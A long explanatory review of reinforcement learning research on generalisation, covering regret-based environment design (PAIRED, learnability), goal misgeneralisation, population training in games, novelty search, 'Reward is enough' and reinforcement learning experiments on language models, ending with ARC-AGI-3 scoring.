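*Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Yang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of transfer to new tasks. The model learns from recordings of simulated robots, each labelled with the preferences that guided the robot. The researchers held back 30% of the preferences from training. On these, the model did better with no further training than a new model did after 1,000 training steps on them. In Hopper, its hypervolume was more than twice as large.

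They then trained the model on five robot tasks and gave it 1,000 further steps on a sixth. It did better than a new model trained for the same 1,000 steps, and better than an earlier multi-objective method with the same preparation. But they acknowledge that they haven't separated the benefit of learning about trade-offs from the benefit of training on robot movement in general. A model trained on the same recordings with a single reward might have gained as much. Two of the six tasks also use the same one-legged robot, so when one of them was the new task, the model had already trained on a very similar task.

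Even when an agent offers a good set of policies, their returns may be a poor guide to choosing one. In *Objective-Behavior Alignment*, Mone, Osika and colleagues (2026) built a game in which a submarine trades the value of a treasure against the time needed to reach it. Two policies with nearly the same returns may send the submarine in opposite directions. If one route crosses a country's territorial waters, the user may care about that far more than about a small difference in treasure, but no component of the reward measures it. Mone and colleagues propose comparing the policies' recorded behaviour as well as their returns. Software can then flag pairs with similar returns but different behaviour, though people still have to judge whether the difference matters.

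## Can training target regret, or an objective that moves with the agent?

Keeping rewards separate doesn't settle how much each environment should count. Another approach is to ask how much better an agent could have done in each environment. This shortfall is its regret, the best achievable score minus the agent's own. The decision rule called minimax regret, which goes back to the statistician Leonard Savage, picks the policy π whose largest regret is smallest:

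minimise over π: max over θ of [best(θ) − score(π, θ)]

Here θ is an environment and best(θ) is the highest score that any policy can achieve in it.

In the running example, suppose 0.9 is the best achievable score in each of the three environments. We then add a fourth, nearly impossible environment, where the best achievable score is 0.05 and all four agents score 0. The table gives each agent's regret.

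| Agent | Environment 1 | Environment 2 | Environment 3 | Environment 4 | Largest regret | Worst score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0 |
| B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.8 | 0 |
| D | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0 |

With only the first three environments, D ranks first on both worst score and largest regret. Adding the fourth makes all the worst scores equal but doesn't change any agent's largest regret, because no agent could have gained much there. An entirely impossible environment would add no regret.

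This advantage depends on how the scores are scaled. If we divide each score by the best achievable score, as XLand did, every agent has a regret of 1 in environment 4, so the largest regret no longer distinguishes them either. Minimax regret doesn't require weights for the environments, but someone must still decide that 0.05 points in one environment matter less than 0.45 in another.

The largest regret is not a monotone score, because A could improve from 0.5 to 0.7 in environment 2 and its largest regret would still be 0.8. An ordinary reward can't express it either. The random mixture of A, B and C has a largest expected regret of 0.4, so it ranks above all three specialists, but an expected sum of rewards can't rank a mixture above every agent in it. Training can still target minimax regret if the probabilities of the environments change as the agent learns.

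### An adversary that builds levels

In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (2020), Dennis, Jaques and colleagues proposed a way to do this. In unsupervised environment design, the developer supplies an environment with free parameters, such as the positions of the walls in a maze, and a program chooses their values during training. Each set of values defines a level.

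If the program chooses levels at random, the scattered blocks seldom form anything like a maze. If it chooses the levels on which the agent scores lowest, it soon learns to put the goal where no agent can reach it. PAIRED, a method from Dennis and colleagues, chooses levels with high regret. It trains three networks: the protagonist (the agent we want), a second agent called the antagonist, and an adversary that builds the levels.

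1. The adversary places the agent's starting point, then the goal, then the obstacles one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each play several episodes in the finished level.
3. The estimated regret is the antagonist's best return minus the protagonist's average return.
4. The adversary and the antagonist receive this number as their reward. The protagonist receives its negative.

In an impossible level, both agents score zero, so the adversary earns nothing. To earn a reward, it has to build levels that the antagonist can solve and the protagonist can't. If quick solutions earn more, the adversary gains most from the easiest of these levels, because the antagonist solves them fastest. As the protagonist learns to solve them, the adversary has to build harder ones.

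The protagonist can't affect the antagonist's return, so for the protagonist, minimising regret in any given level is the same as maximising its own return. PAIRED differs from ordinary training in the levels the protagonist trains on. Each of the three networks also learns from a single number.

Dennis and colleagues prove that if the three networks reach a Nash equilibrium, and the adversary and antagonist together respond as well as possible to the protagonist, the protagonist follows a minimax-regret policy. They acknowledge that training may never reach such a point. They also prove that minimax regret picks a policy that succeeds wherever success is possible, if such a policy exists and success is clearly distinct from failure. For example, if failure always earns 0 and success earns between 0.8 and 1, a policy that succeeds in every solvable level has a regret of at most 0.2, while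 one that fails in any solvable level has a regret of at least 0.8 there.

They tested the agents on hand-designed mazes that no agent had trained on. The table gives success rates for the two hardest mazes, over five training runs with ten attempts each.

| How the training levels were chosen | Labyrinth | Maze |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 0% | 0% |
| To minimise the agent's score | 10% | 0% |
| PAIRED | 40% | 18% |

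PAIRED did much better than the alternatives, but its agents still failed in most attempts.

Even exact regret can be a poor guide to training if some of it is unavoidable. In the earlier example of a prize behind one of two doors, a policy that always opened the right door would score 1, but the agent can average only 0.5, so its regret stays at 0.5 however long it trains. An adversary that looks for the highest regret will keep choosing the doors over a maze where the agent could learn to remove its regret of 0.4. *No Regrets* (Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) credits earlier work by Beukman and others with showing that training can stagnate in this way.

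### Stand-ins for true regret

Calculating regret requires knowing the best possible return in each level, but as *TRACED* (2025) points out, the optimal policy is unknown in complex environments. PAIRED uses the antagonist's return instead, so if neither agent can solve a solvable level, the estimated regret is zero.

Many later methods don't train an adversary. Prioritised level replay generates levels at random, estimates the agent's regret in each, and keeps the highest-scoring levels for more training. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (2022) introduced ACCEL, which also makes small random edits to those levels. These methods usually estimate regret in one of two ways:

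- Maximum Monte Carlo takes the highest return the agent has ever earned in the level and subtracts the return it now expects.
- Positive value loss looks at the moments when the agent did better than it expected and averages the size of the surprise over the episode.

Rutherford and colleagues checked whether these estimates pick useful levels. They used a simulated robot that navigates to a goal using distance sensors, and collected 2,500 levels spread evenly from never solved to always solved. Maximum Monte Carlo rose slightly with the robot's success rate, although regret in a solvable level should fall as success rises. Positive value loss varied so much that it often favoured levels the robot had already mastered. Both estimates depend on the robot's predictions of its own returns, and Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the robot, which sees little of its surroundings, predicts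 these poorly.

They instead choose levels by learnability, which they define as p(1 − p), where p is the agent's success rate in the level. Learnability is highest, at 0.25, when the agent succeeds half the time. It falls to 0.09 at a success rate of 90% and to zero if the agent always succeeds or always fails. With the default settings, their method tries the agent on 5,000 random levels, keeps the 1,000 with the highest learnability, and draws half of the training levels from these. It repeats this as the agent improves.

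The robot test used 10,000 new solvable levels. Each method was scored on the levels where it did worst, which were run again so that bad luck in the first attempts wouldn't count. Agents trained by learnability did better on their worst levels than agents trained with either regret estimate. But agents trained using the failure rate, with only solvable levels allowed, did about as well as those trained by learnability. On solvable levels the failure rate is close to true regret, so the weakness seems to lie in the estimates rather than in regret as a target. When the failure-rate method could also choose unsolvable levels, it did badly, because the failure rate is highest on levels that can't be solved.

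Learnability applies only to tasks with a clear success or failure, and it ignores levels the agent always fails, although regret may be highest there. In *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation*, Mead, Lacerda and colleagues (2026) found a case where this may matter by adding a key and a locked door to the usual mazes. In most random levels the agent can ignore both, but in a few it has to fetch the key first. Agents trained by learnability did poorly on test mazes that required the key, and agents trained by prioritised level replay with either of the usual regret estimates did extremely poorly.

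Mead and colleagues propose a new estimate of regret, based on how far an agent's expected return falls during an episode. Suppose the agent expects a return of 0.3 at the start and 0.8 once it has picked up the key, but then gets lost. If these expectations are correct and the environment involves no chance, the best policy can earn at least 0.8 (ignoring discounting), so the regret at the start is at least 0.5. With this estimate, prioritised level replay became the best of the existing methods on the key mazes.

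Their own method did better still. It trains an adversary that builds each part of the level only when the agent is about to see it, so the adversary can learn which of its choices caused trouble. The method's lead grew with larger training mazes, because random generation rarely produces a large maze in which the key matters. However, training took about four times as long. The new estimate also depends on the agent's expectations, which may be too high in an impossible level, so Mead and colleagues set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. Like learnability, the method therefore skips the levels furthest beyond the agent's ability.

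Researchers have not settled on one estimate. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* (2026) uses learnability, citing results from Rutherford and colleagues. *DiscoGen* (2026), which generates research tasks for AI systems, leaves the choice of score open. It describes regret as the theoretically principled option and learnability as one of the more empirically motivated ones.

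### Regret and the wrong goal

An agent that runs past the coin in CoinRun is capable but has learned the wrong goal, a failure called goal misgeneralisation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) argues that minimising the largest regret should prevent it.

Their main example is a mouse that searches a maze for cheese, which is nearly always in the top left corner during training. Suppose returns run from 0 to 1 and the cheese is elsewhere in 1% of levels. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 in average return, so training that stops slightly short of the optimum may well produce such a mouse. But its regret can be close to 1 in a level where the cheese is elsewhere. An adversary that looks for high regret will keep choosing such levels until the mouse goes for the cheese.

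Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove both halves of this argument. If the share of levels that distinguish the two goals is no larger than the error training tolerates, a policy that pursues the wrong goal can count as nearly optimal on average. If a policy's largest regret is within ε of the minimum, its average return is within ε of the best possible for any mix of levels in the family. The second result assumes the agent can see everything relevant about the level, and the guarantee is weaker when it can't, as with the two doors.

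They then trained agents on three tasks, varying the share of distinguishing levels from one in 100,000 to one in ten. With randomly chosen levels, the mouse learned to go for the cheese only when the cheese was away from the corner in about 10% of the levels. All the regret-based methods succeeded with 1%, and some with less. In a second task, where the cheese usually lay on a dish, training on randomly chosen levels needed only about 1%.

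In the third task, which involved keys and chests, ACCEL's performance depended heavily on how it estimated regret. Most training levels had 3 keys and 10 chests, so collecting every key was sensible. The distinguishing levels had 10 keys and 3 chests, so an agent that kept collecting keys wasted its time. When ACCEL estimated the best possible return from the highest return so far, it did worse than random training. The agent rarely earned a high return in the distinguishing levels by chance, so ACCEL's estimate of its regret there was small. When a separate algorithm calculated the exact best return, ACCEL avoided the wrong goal in all three tasks, even with the smallest share of distinguishing levels.

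Such an algorithm is available for small mazes but not for most tasks of interest. The adversary must also be able to produce distinguishing levels. If the random generator never makes them, replaying its levels can't help. ACCEL still succeeded in a version where its edits could create them.

Learnability might work less well here, although Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that nobody had studied it in this setting. If the mouse always ignores cheese outside the corner, its success rate in those levels is zero, so their learnability is zero.

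The proof also assumes that the reward is correct in the rare levels, because minimax regret can make an agent follow a reward everywhere but can't correct that reward. If the designer's code mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner, a mouse that went there and ignored the cheese would have no regret.

### Games in which "stronger" has no fixed meaning

Regret compares an agent with a best achievable score, so that score has to stay fixed. In a competitive game, the opponents are part of the environment, and the best achievable score may change if they are learning too. The XLand team cited a 2019 paper on zero-sum games in which Balduzzi and colleagues analyse how learning can cycle, with agents beating their latest opponents without improving overall.

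They consider symmetric games for two players in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Let φ(v, w) be the probability that agent v beats agent w, minus one half. They prove that every such game is the sum of two parts:

- In the transitive part, each agent has a rating f, and results depend only on the difference, f(v) − f(w). Training against any opponent then favours the same agent.
- In the cyclic part, each agent's results against all the others average zero, so every advantage comes with a weakness. Rock-paper-scissors is purely cyclic.

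Suppose agent X beats Y in 90% of games, Y beats Z in 90%, and Z beats X in 60%. An agent's rating is its average win rate against all three agents, minus 0.5, where a game against itself counts as half a win. The ratings are then 0.1 for X, 0 for Y and −0.1 for Z.

| Match | Result (φ) | Transitive part | Cyclic part |
|---|---|---|---|
| X against Y | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Y against Z | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
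| Z against X | 0.1 | −0.2 | 0.3 |

X has the highest rating but usually loses to Z. The ratings also depend on how common each agent is, so someone has to choose the agents' weights, as with environments. If Z counts twice, Y's rating rises to 0.1 and X's falls to 0.05, which puts Y ahead of X.

The cyclic part causes trouble for self-play, in which an agent trains against its own latest version. Each version may beat the one before it and yet lose to a much earlier one. Balduzzi and colleagues therefore give up the search for a best agent and try to build a population that covers the different ways of playing well. Their algorithm, PSRO_rN (short for "policy-space response oracles" with a "rectified Nash" response), works as follows:

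1. Play all the agents in the population against one another.
2. Find a Nash equilibrium, which is a mixture of agents that no agent in the population beats on average.
3. For each agent with a positive probability in the mixture, train a new agent that starts as its copy. It plays only against agents in the mixture that the original beats or ties with, weighted by their probabilities.
4. Add the new agents to the population and repeat.

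Training agents against opponents they already beat can make a population more diverse. If paper trains against rock, it gets better at what it already does, and the population covers more styles. If rock trains against paper, which beats it, rock becomes more like scissors, and if every agent trains this way, the three styles drift towards one another. Training against the whole equilibrium mixture may achieve nothing, because an equal mixture of rock, paper and scissors already ties with everyone.

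Balduzzi and colleagues tested PSRO_rN on two games about dividing limited resources. In one of them, Colonel Blotto, each player distributes 10 coins over three areas, and whoever puts more coins on an area wins it. With the same amount of training, PSRO_rN produced stronger populations in both games than self-play, training against the equilibrium mixture or training against all earlier agents equally. The comparison excluded the computation needed to play every agent against every other, which grows with the square of the population size.

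The algorithm produces a set of agents, so someone facing a new opponent still has to pick one or mix them. Balduzzi and colleagues also say the algorithm can fail if every agent has some trick that works against only one opponent, because it will keep finding such tricks and fill the population with narrow specialists.

Even this method increases a single number, which Balduzzi and colleagues call effective diversity:

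diversity = Σ p(v) · p(w) · max(φ(v, w), 0), summed over all pairs of agents

Here p(v) is the probability of agent v in the equilibrium. For rock-paper-scissors players who win their favourable matches 60% of the time, the diversity is about 0.03. If they always win those matches, it rises to about 0.17. But if a new agent beats all the others, the equilibrium consists of that agent alone and the diversity falls to zero. So diversity can guide the search for varied strategies, but it doesn't measure general ability.

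### When a fixed measure leads away from the goal

Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley object more generally to fixed objectives. A search guided by a measure of progress keeps the small changes that improve its score, but the steps towards a distant goal may not improve that score. *Novelty Search and the Problem with Objectives* argues that the more ambitious the objective is, the less informative the score becomes.

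Suppose a robot in a maze is scored by its closeness to the exit, and a dead end stops just short of the exit while the true route first leads away from it. The search discards robots that start on the true route because they score worse than those that enter the dead end. Lehman and Stanley (2011), in *Abandoning Objectives*, call such a measure deceptive.

They compared a search that rewards closeness to the exit with novelty search, which rewards robots for ending up somewhere earlier robots have not. Novelty search does not reward nearing the exit, but once robots have filled the dead ends, the only new places left are further along the true route. It did significantly better in the maze and in a task where a simulated two-legged robot learned to walk. In harder mazes, novelty search nearly always succeeded, while the search by closeness almost always failed.

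This is good evidence that the number we want to maximise can be a bad training signal, as Singh, Lewis and Barto's thirsty creature also showed. The goal itself could still be a number, since the experimenters judged success by whether a robot reached the exit. Rewarding distance travelled along the true route would also have worked, but the experimenters would have needed to know the route to calculate it.

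Novelty is also a number that someone has to define. Comparing the robots' final positions works well in a walled maze, because the walls limit where they can end up. In an open field, a search could keep finding new positions forever without learning anything useful. If it compared the robots' exact paths, it could spend a long time finding slightly different ways to move along the same corridor.

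Woolley and Stanley ask in *On the Deleterious Effects of A Priori Objectives on Evolution and Representation* whether merely setting an objective in advance has hidden drawbacks. They note that natural evolution has produced complex organisms without a preset objective.

### Open-ended learning

Open-ended learning applies this idea to environments as well as agents. The best-known early example is POET, which Wang, Lehman and colleagues (2019), in *Paired Open-Ended Trailblazer (POET)*, tested on a simulated two-legged walker in obstacle courses. Each course has its own agent. *Co-optimising Robot Morphology and Controller in a Simulated Open-Ended Environment* (2021) describes three repeated steps:

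1. If a course's agent scores above a set minimum, the course may reproduce. The algorithm picks some of these courses at random and alters them to make new ones, with a preference for novelty.
2. Each agent trains on its own course.
3. If an agent from another course does better than the course's own agent, a copy of it takes over.

The last step lets a skill learned on one course help on another. Wang and colleagues report that POET solved many courses that an agent couldn't learn by training on them directly, or even by training on a series of courses leading straight to the hard one. The useful intermediate courses were apparently not the obvious ones, which supports Lehman and Stanley's argument.

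However, POET's agents specialise in their own courses. In the running example, POET would accept A, B and C, each in the environment that suits it. Dennis and colleagues also point out that the POET research didn't test whether its agents did better in new environments.

Later systems let more of the training problem change. *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025) extends environment design to pairs of a task and a level, so the goal can vary along with the surroundings. In *COvolve* (2026), language models write both the policies and the environments, and the two play a zero-sum game.

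Jiang, Rocktäschel and Grefenstette (2022), in *General Intelligence Requires Rethinking Exploration*, argue that an agent can keep becoming more general only if it keeps exploring beyond any fixed simulator or dataset. Collecting more data isn't enough if the agent's own habits determine what it collects. They give the example of a shopping assistant that finds good deals on Amazon, so it visits Amazon more often and trains on more of its pages. Eventually it stops looking elsewhere, even if other shops are cheaper.

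They define "more general" by comparing two models on a given set of tasks. One model is more general than another if it exceeds a minimum standard on more tasks and does at least as well as the other on every task where the other meets the standard. This is a partial order, and it depends on the standard. If the standard is 0.6, specialist A in the running example is more general than D, because A passes in environment 1 and D passes nowhere. If it is 0.4, D passes in three environments and A in two, but D scores lower than A in environments 1 and 2, so neither is more general.

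The definition helps to explain why neither novelty nor the number of solved tasks is a reliable sign of general ability. An agent that learns ten new tasks and forgets five old ones can solve more tasks than before, but by this definition it has not become more general. The definition doesn't deal with near-copies, though, which distort a count of tasks just as they distort an average. A walker that learns to jump could solve a thousand tasks with slightly different gaps using that one new skill. Someone must still decide which tasks belong in the set. Jiang and colleagues suggest the tasks that people do, would do or would benefit from, but this leaves open how many of each kind to include.

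### Where the score goes

Each of these methods ranks levels, tasks or opponents by some rule, even if nobody ranks the agents.

| Method | What it selects for training | What the designer chooses |
|---|---|---|
| PAIRED | Levels where the antagonist does much better than the protagonist | The family of levels, the reward and its units |
| Learnability | Levels the agent solves about half the time | The level generator and what counts as success |
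| PSRO_rN | Opponents in the equilibrium that the agent beats or ties with | The game and the training method |
| POET | New variations on courses whose agents have passed a minimum score | The minimum score, the kinds of obstacle and the measure of novelty |

Jiang and colleagues state that when a teacher proposes environments for a student to learn from, each choice of payoff for the teacher leads to a different curriculum. They suggest a good payoff should favour environments where the student can still improve, where it can learn efficiently, and where the right behaviour doesn't conflict with the right behaviour elsewhere. The last condition resembles Irpan and Song's principle of unchanged optimality. It avoids the conflicts between environments that make an overall score controversial, but someone has to decide which environments to exclude.

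PAIRED changes the mix of levels during training, but its target stays the same, which is to minimise the agent's largest regret over a fixed family of levels. If we could calculate that regret, we could use it to compare any two agents. So we can train on an overall score even if no reward can express it, because an adversary can change the environments instead. This weakens the argument that such goals are out of reach for training.

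POET and novelty search have no such fixed target, so they don't have to compare A with D, which may help them find skills that nobody would have thought to reward. But neither method shows whether the agents are becoming more capable or only more varied. To find out, researchers have to test the agents, which again requires an overall score.

The choice of test levels can determine which training method looks best. Dennis and colleagues and Mead and colleagues used small sets of levels designed by people, which Rutherford and colleagues criticise as arbitrary. In the single-robot experiment by Rutherford and colleagues, all the training methods had similar average success over the full set of 10,000 levels, but learnability did best on the levels where each method did worst. Whether learnability was an improvement therefore depended on how much those levels should count.

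## Does generalisation need a reward of its own?

The methods described so far all try to measure generalisation or train for it. On a rival view, an ordinary reward should be enough, because an agent in a varied enough world can't earn much reward without generalising.

Silver, Singh and colleagues (2021), in *Reward is enough*, make the best-known case that generalisation needs no reward of its own. They propose that intelligence and its associated abilities all serve to maximise reward. A squirrel that only needs to reduce its hunger still has to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead rivals who might steal them. They also argue that the choice of reward hardly matters. An agent rewarded for every round pebble it collected might have to learn about tides, use vehicles, persuade people to help and even set up a pebble-collecting company.

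*Reward is enough* is about what an agent learns while it pursues one goal. Richard Sutton co-wrote it, but his reward hypothesis is a separate idea about whether a reward can express any goal.

### One long life instead of many environments

Researchers usually define generalisation as carrying a solution over from one environment to another. Silver and colleagues prefer to think of a single complex environment in which the agent keeps meeting new situations. An animal that eats fruit may find a new tree every day, and it may also be injured or face a drought. Their argument has four steps:

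1. A rich environment keeps putting the agent in situations it has not met before.
2. The agent can't store everything it might need to know. A person born in the Arctic has to deal with polar bears and one born in Africa with lions, and nobody can prepare for every possible life.
3. The agent therefore earns more if it can apply past experience to new situations.
4. An agent that keeps adjusting its behaviour to earn more reward will eventually acquire every ability that its environment repeatedly demands.

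A lifetime's return still weights different kinds of situation, even though nobody has to rank the specialist A against the generalist D. Each kind counts according to how often it comes up and how much reward is at stake. In the running example, A would earn more than the other three agents if it spent nearly all its days in environment 1. Nature sets these proportions for an animal, while the developer sets them for an agent in a simulator by deciding what the simulator contains.

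Silver and colleagues accept that different rewards and environments may produce forms of intelligence with "incomparable" abilities. They therefore agree that some agents are hard to rank, but they deny that training a capable agent requires ranking them.

The fourth step is the weakest, because it covers only abilities that the environment repeatedly requires. In CoinRun, for example, the agent never had to distinguish the coin from the end of the level. Silver and colleagues also give no guarantee about how much experience an agent needs, and they concede that learning will fail in some environments. With unlimited time, even the simulated creature that needed a penalty for thirst might have learned from a reward for fitness alone.

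"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero as its main example. AlphaZero learned to play Go from a reward of +1 for a win and −1 for a loss. It discovered new openings and learned to play safe when ahead, without a separate reward for either. The same algorithm also mastered chess, but only by training on chess, where it learned different abilities. Although the learning method was general, each trained player specialised in one game because winning at Go doesn't require the ability to play chess.

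Vamplew and colleagues object that an agent with a scalar reward can't adapt when its goal changes, but this doesn't affect the argument about a fixed goal. TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis "so vague as to be almost meaningless". This criticism has some merit, because if an agent fails to generalise, a defender can always reply that its environment was not rich enough. To test the hypothesis, we have to vary the richness of the environment and see whether generalisation changes with it.

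### Asking instead of optimising

In 2021 the robotics researcher Eric Jang also argued that generality needs no reward of its own, but he doubted that reinforcement learning was the way to get it. His blog post *Just Ask for Generalization* starts from the observation that generalisation depends more on large amounts of varied data than on clever design. If so, developers should use whichever training method absorbs varied data fastest.

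Reinforcement learning is slow at this because it has to estimate how well the current policy does before it can improve it. To measure a success rate of about 50% to within 2 percentage points takes roughly 2,400 trials, and that is for one task. A general-purpose robot might face millions. Supervised learning, which trains a network to reproduce known answers, needs no such trials. Jang therefore recommends three steps:

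1. Train a large network by supervised learning on a huge, varied dataset.
2. Include many tasks related to the wanted one, not just the wanted one.
3. Label each example with a description, preferably in ordinary language, and later ask for the wanted behaviour by describing it.

The Decision Transformer, for example, learns from recordings of good and bad policies, each labelled with the return that followed, and users ask it for behaviour that matches a high return. The label is still a single number, but the network learns what behaviour goes with each return instead of being pushed towards the highest. Jang also cites AlphaStar, which plays the strategy game StarCraft. Its developers found that imitating all human players, with their skill levels as labels, worked better than imitating only experts.

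Silver and colleagues doubt that recorded data can be enough, since recordings of squirrels collecting nuts, for example, are unlikely to show how to build a nut-harvesting machine. Jang points to a partial answer, a method called D-REX, which adds noise to a mediocre policy, assumes that the noisier versions are worse, and trains a model to rank them. The model can then recognise behaviour that is better than any in the recordings. This takes an agent somewhat beyond its data, but building a nut-harvesting machine would require going much further.

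The two arguments make different assumptions about richness. Silver and colleagues assume a world that keeps requiring new abilities, and an agent that can act in it long enough to learn them. Jang assumes a dataset so varied that the wanted behaviour is close to something in it. *Scalable Environments Drive Generalizable Agents* (2026) adds that more practice in a world with fixed rules can't replace practice in worlds with different rules. This is compatible with Silver and colleagues' argument, since we can treat many worlds as parts of one large one, but it suggests that a single game or website will not be rich enough, however long the agent spends there.

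Today's language models combine the two approaches. Pretraining on text resembles Jang's first step, and reinforcement learning follows. In one common form of reinforcement learning, a program checks the model's answers and rewards the correct ones. The experiments below all begin with pretrained models, so they test what reward adds to training on broad data, not what reward can do alone.

### Training in one environment

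In *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026) studied reinforcement learning in a narrow environment. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small language model, in one of four text environments and tested it in the other three. In preliminary experiments, the model's scores rose in the training environment but fell in the others.

The loss depended on where the model had trained.

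| Training environment | Task | Information in each observation | Planning difficulty | Performance in the other environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebShop | Find a product to buy | High | Low | Medium |
| Sokoban | Push a box to a target | High | High | High |
| ALFWorld | Household tasks | Low | Medium | Low |
| SciWorld | Laboratory tasks | Medium | High | High |

Training on Sokoban prepared the model better for SciWorld than training on ALFWorld did, even though ALFWorld is more like SciWorld, since both involve handling objects in rooms. Liu and colleagues attribute this to how much information the model has to process and how hard it has to plan. Four environments are too few to establish this, so they also tested the effect of information directly by adding small amounts of irrelevant text to what the model saw in training. This consistently improved results in the other environments,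 which supports the idea that generalisation depends on what the model has to do in an environment, even if the only added task is ignoring irrelevant text.

However, the model had sometimes been trained on the other environments. It almost never succeeded in WebShop or SciWorld at first, so its success rates there could hardly have fallen. In one version of the experiment, the researchers therefore gave it 20 steps of reinforcement learning in WebShop beforehand, which raised its success rate there to 34.4%. In another, they added supervised training on demonstrations from SciWorld, ALFWorld and WebShop. So the falling scores partly reflect forgetting, not only a failure to learn something general. The supervised training kept performance stable in the environments it covered, but performance dropped significantly in those it left out.

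### Training in hundreds of environments

The best test of variety comes from Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025), in *RLVE*. They built 400 environments, each a program that generates problems of one type and checks the answers. The problems include sorting a list, solving a Sudoku and finding an integral. They set aside 50 environments for testing, with 50 problems from each, and trained models on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of the rest. The models had 1.5 or 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. Performance on the held-out environments improved consistently as the number of training environments grew.

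Each training problem came from an environment chosen with equal probability, so this is close to training on a plain average across environments. But when a model solves at least 90% of the hardest problems it currently gets in one environment, that environment starts to produce harder ones.

The team then trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model on all 400 environments. The model had already trained for more than 20,000 hours of processor time on a large, varied set of problems and had nearly stopped improving. The new training raised its average score on six tests of mathematics, coding and logic by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing the original training instead raised it by 0.49 points and used more than three times as much computation. In a separate comparison with the same training set-up, another model gained about 2 points more from the 400 environments than from a dataset of 103,000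 mathematics problems.

This is good evidence that the earlier training lacked variety, not just time. Adaptive difficulty probably contributed as well, since it improved held-out results when Zeng and colleagues trained on only one environment. The held-out environments came from the same designers as the training ones, so they were new types of problem but not a new kind of activity.

These studies also show how developers deal with the units of different rewards. Liu and colleagues used GRPO, a training method in which the model attempts each task several times and each attempt gets the score

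score = (its reward − average reward of the attempts) / (standard deviation of the rewards).

If two attempts out of eight succeed, with rewards of 1 and 0, each success scores about 1.7 and each failure −0.6. Multiplying all the rewards by 1,000 would change nothing, so an environment can't dominate training just because its rewards are large. But the formula gives a success more weight when successes are rarer. If six attempts out of eight succeed, each success scores only 0.6. Zeng and colleagues used a variant that also drops any problem on which all attempts earn the same reward, so problems that the model always or never solves don't count. Selecting levels by learnability has the same effect.

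Two other studies point the same way, although neither isolates the effect of variety. *EnvFactory* (2026) trained three Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, to use software tools in 50, 75 or 85 environments. Each model had supervised training and then reinforcement learning. All three did better on unseen tool-use tasks when trained in more environments. The paper reports diminishing returns because going from 75 to 85 environments helped less than going from 50 to 75. But that is an increase of 10 environments compared with 25, so we would expect a smaller gain even if every environment were equally useful.

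*A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026) compared training on 25,000 real programming problems with training on 20,000 synthetic ones from four environments, again using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The synthetic problems led to better results in mathematics, which neither set covered. In programming, they increased the chance that at least one of ten attempts would succeed. The two sets differed in their source as well as in the number of environments, so either could explain the results.

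### Supervised training and uncheckable answers

Reinforcement learning seems to transfer better than supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model further on worked answers. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) credits Huan and colleagues with showing that reinforcement learning on mathematics improved a model in many other areas, while supervised fine-tuning on mathematics helped little elsewhere. Liu and colleagues also cite Huan's study as evidence that reinforcement learning preserves general ability better. This counts only against a simple reading of Jang's argument, because he recommends supervised learning on very broad data and mathematics is narrow.

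Training on checkable answers has limited benefits for other tasks. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) kept the training algorithm and the number of prompts fixed, and varied only the subject of the prompts and the source of the reward. Rewards for checkable answers improved reasoning, but gains in open-ended conversation levelled off early. When the models were instead trained on open-ended conversation, with rewards from a second model trained on human preferences, their conversation improved far more, and their reasoning and coding also improved substantially.

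One explanation is that conversation covers more kinds of problem than mathematics does, which would fit both Silver's argument and Jang's. But the experiment also replaces a simple reward with a learned estimate of what people like. That estimate already combines many qualities of an answer into one number, reflecting people's judgements about how to weigh them.

*Position* (Han, Pari and colleagues, 2025) attributes the limits of transfer to pretraining. Six language models were given easy programming tasks in two deliberately odd programming languages, with each language's rules in the prompt. Average accuracy was 12% in the first language and 29% in the second. OpenAI's o1, which had extensive reinforcement learning, did far better than the others in the first language, but even with ten examples it sorted a five-element list correctly only 1% of the time. It had no such lead in the second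 language, where both it and GPT-4o failed every task except printing short words. These models date from 2024, so the figures describe an earlier stage of the technology.

Han and colleagues propose using reinforcement learning from the start. In Go on a small board, they compared an agent trained only on reward with agents that first imitated expert players and then trained on reward, with a penalty for departing from the imitation. The reward-only agent won 66% of games when its opponent's penalty was mild and 92% when it was stricter. Without any penalty, they expect both kinds of agent to end up equally good if trained for long enough. The experiment shows that imitation can hold an agent back, but small-board Go has an indisputable reward and few enough positions to explore, and few language tasks have either.

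### A test on unfamiliar games

All of these tests are fairly close to what the models had trained on. The ARC Prize Foundation, which François Chollet co-founded, designed ARC-AGI-3 to be further away. It consists of small turn-based games on a grid of coloured squares, and nobody tells the player the rules or the goal. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) describes 25 public games and 110 deliberately different private ones. ARC Prize tests commercial models on 55 of the private games.

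The result is a single number:

1. For each level the player completes, divide the number of actions a typical successful person needed by the number the player used. Cap this ratio at 1.15 and square it.
2. Average the levels of a game, giving level 1 a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2 and so on. The game's score can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the player completed.
3. Average the games, with equal weights.

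Each step settles a trade-off that Pareto dominance would leave unresolved. Suppose a game has five levels and people need 10 actions for each. A player that completes all five in 20 actions each scores (10/20)² = 25%. A second player that completes only the first three, in 10 actions each, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%. The second player ranks higher even though only the first finished the game. That ranking is defensible for a test of how efficiently a system learns, but someone who needed the game finished would reverse it.

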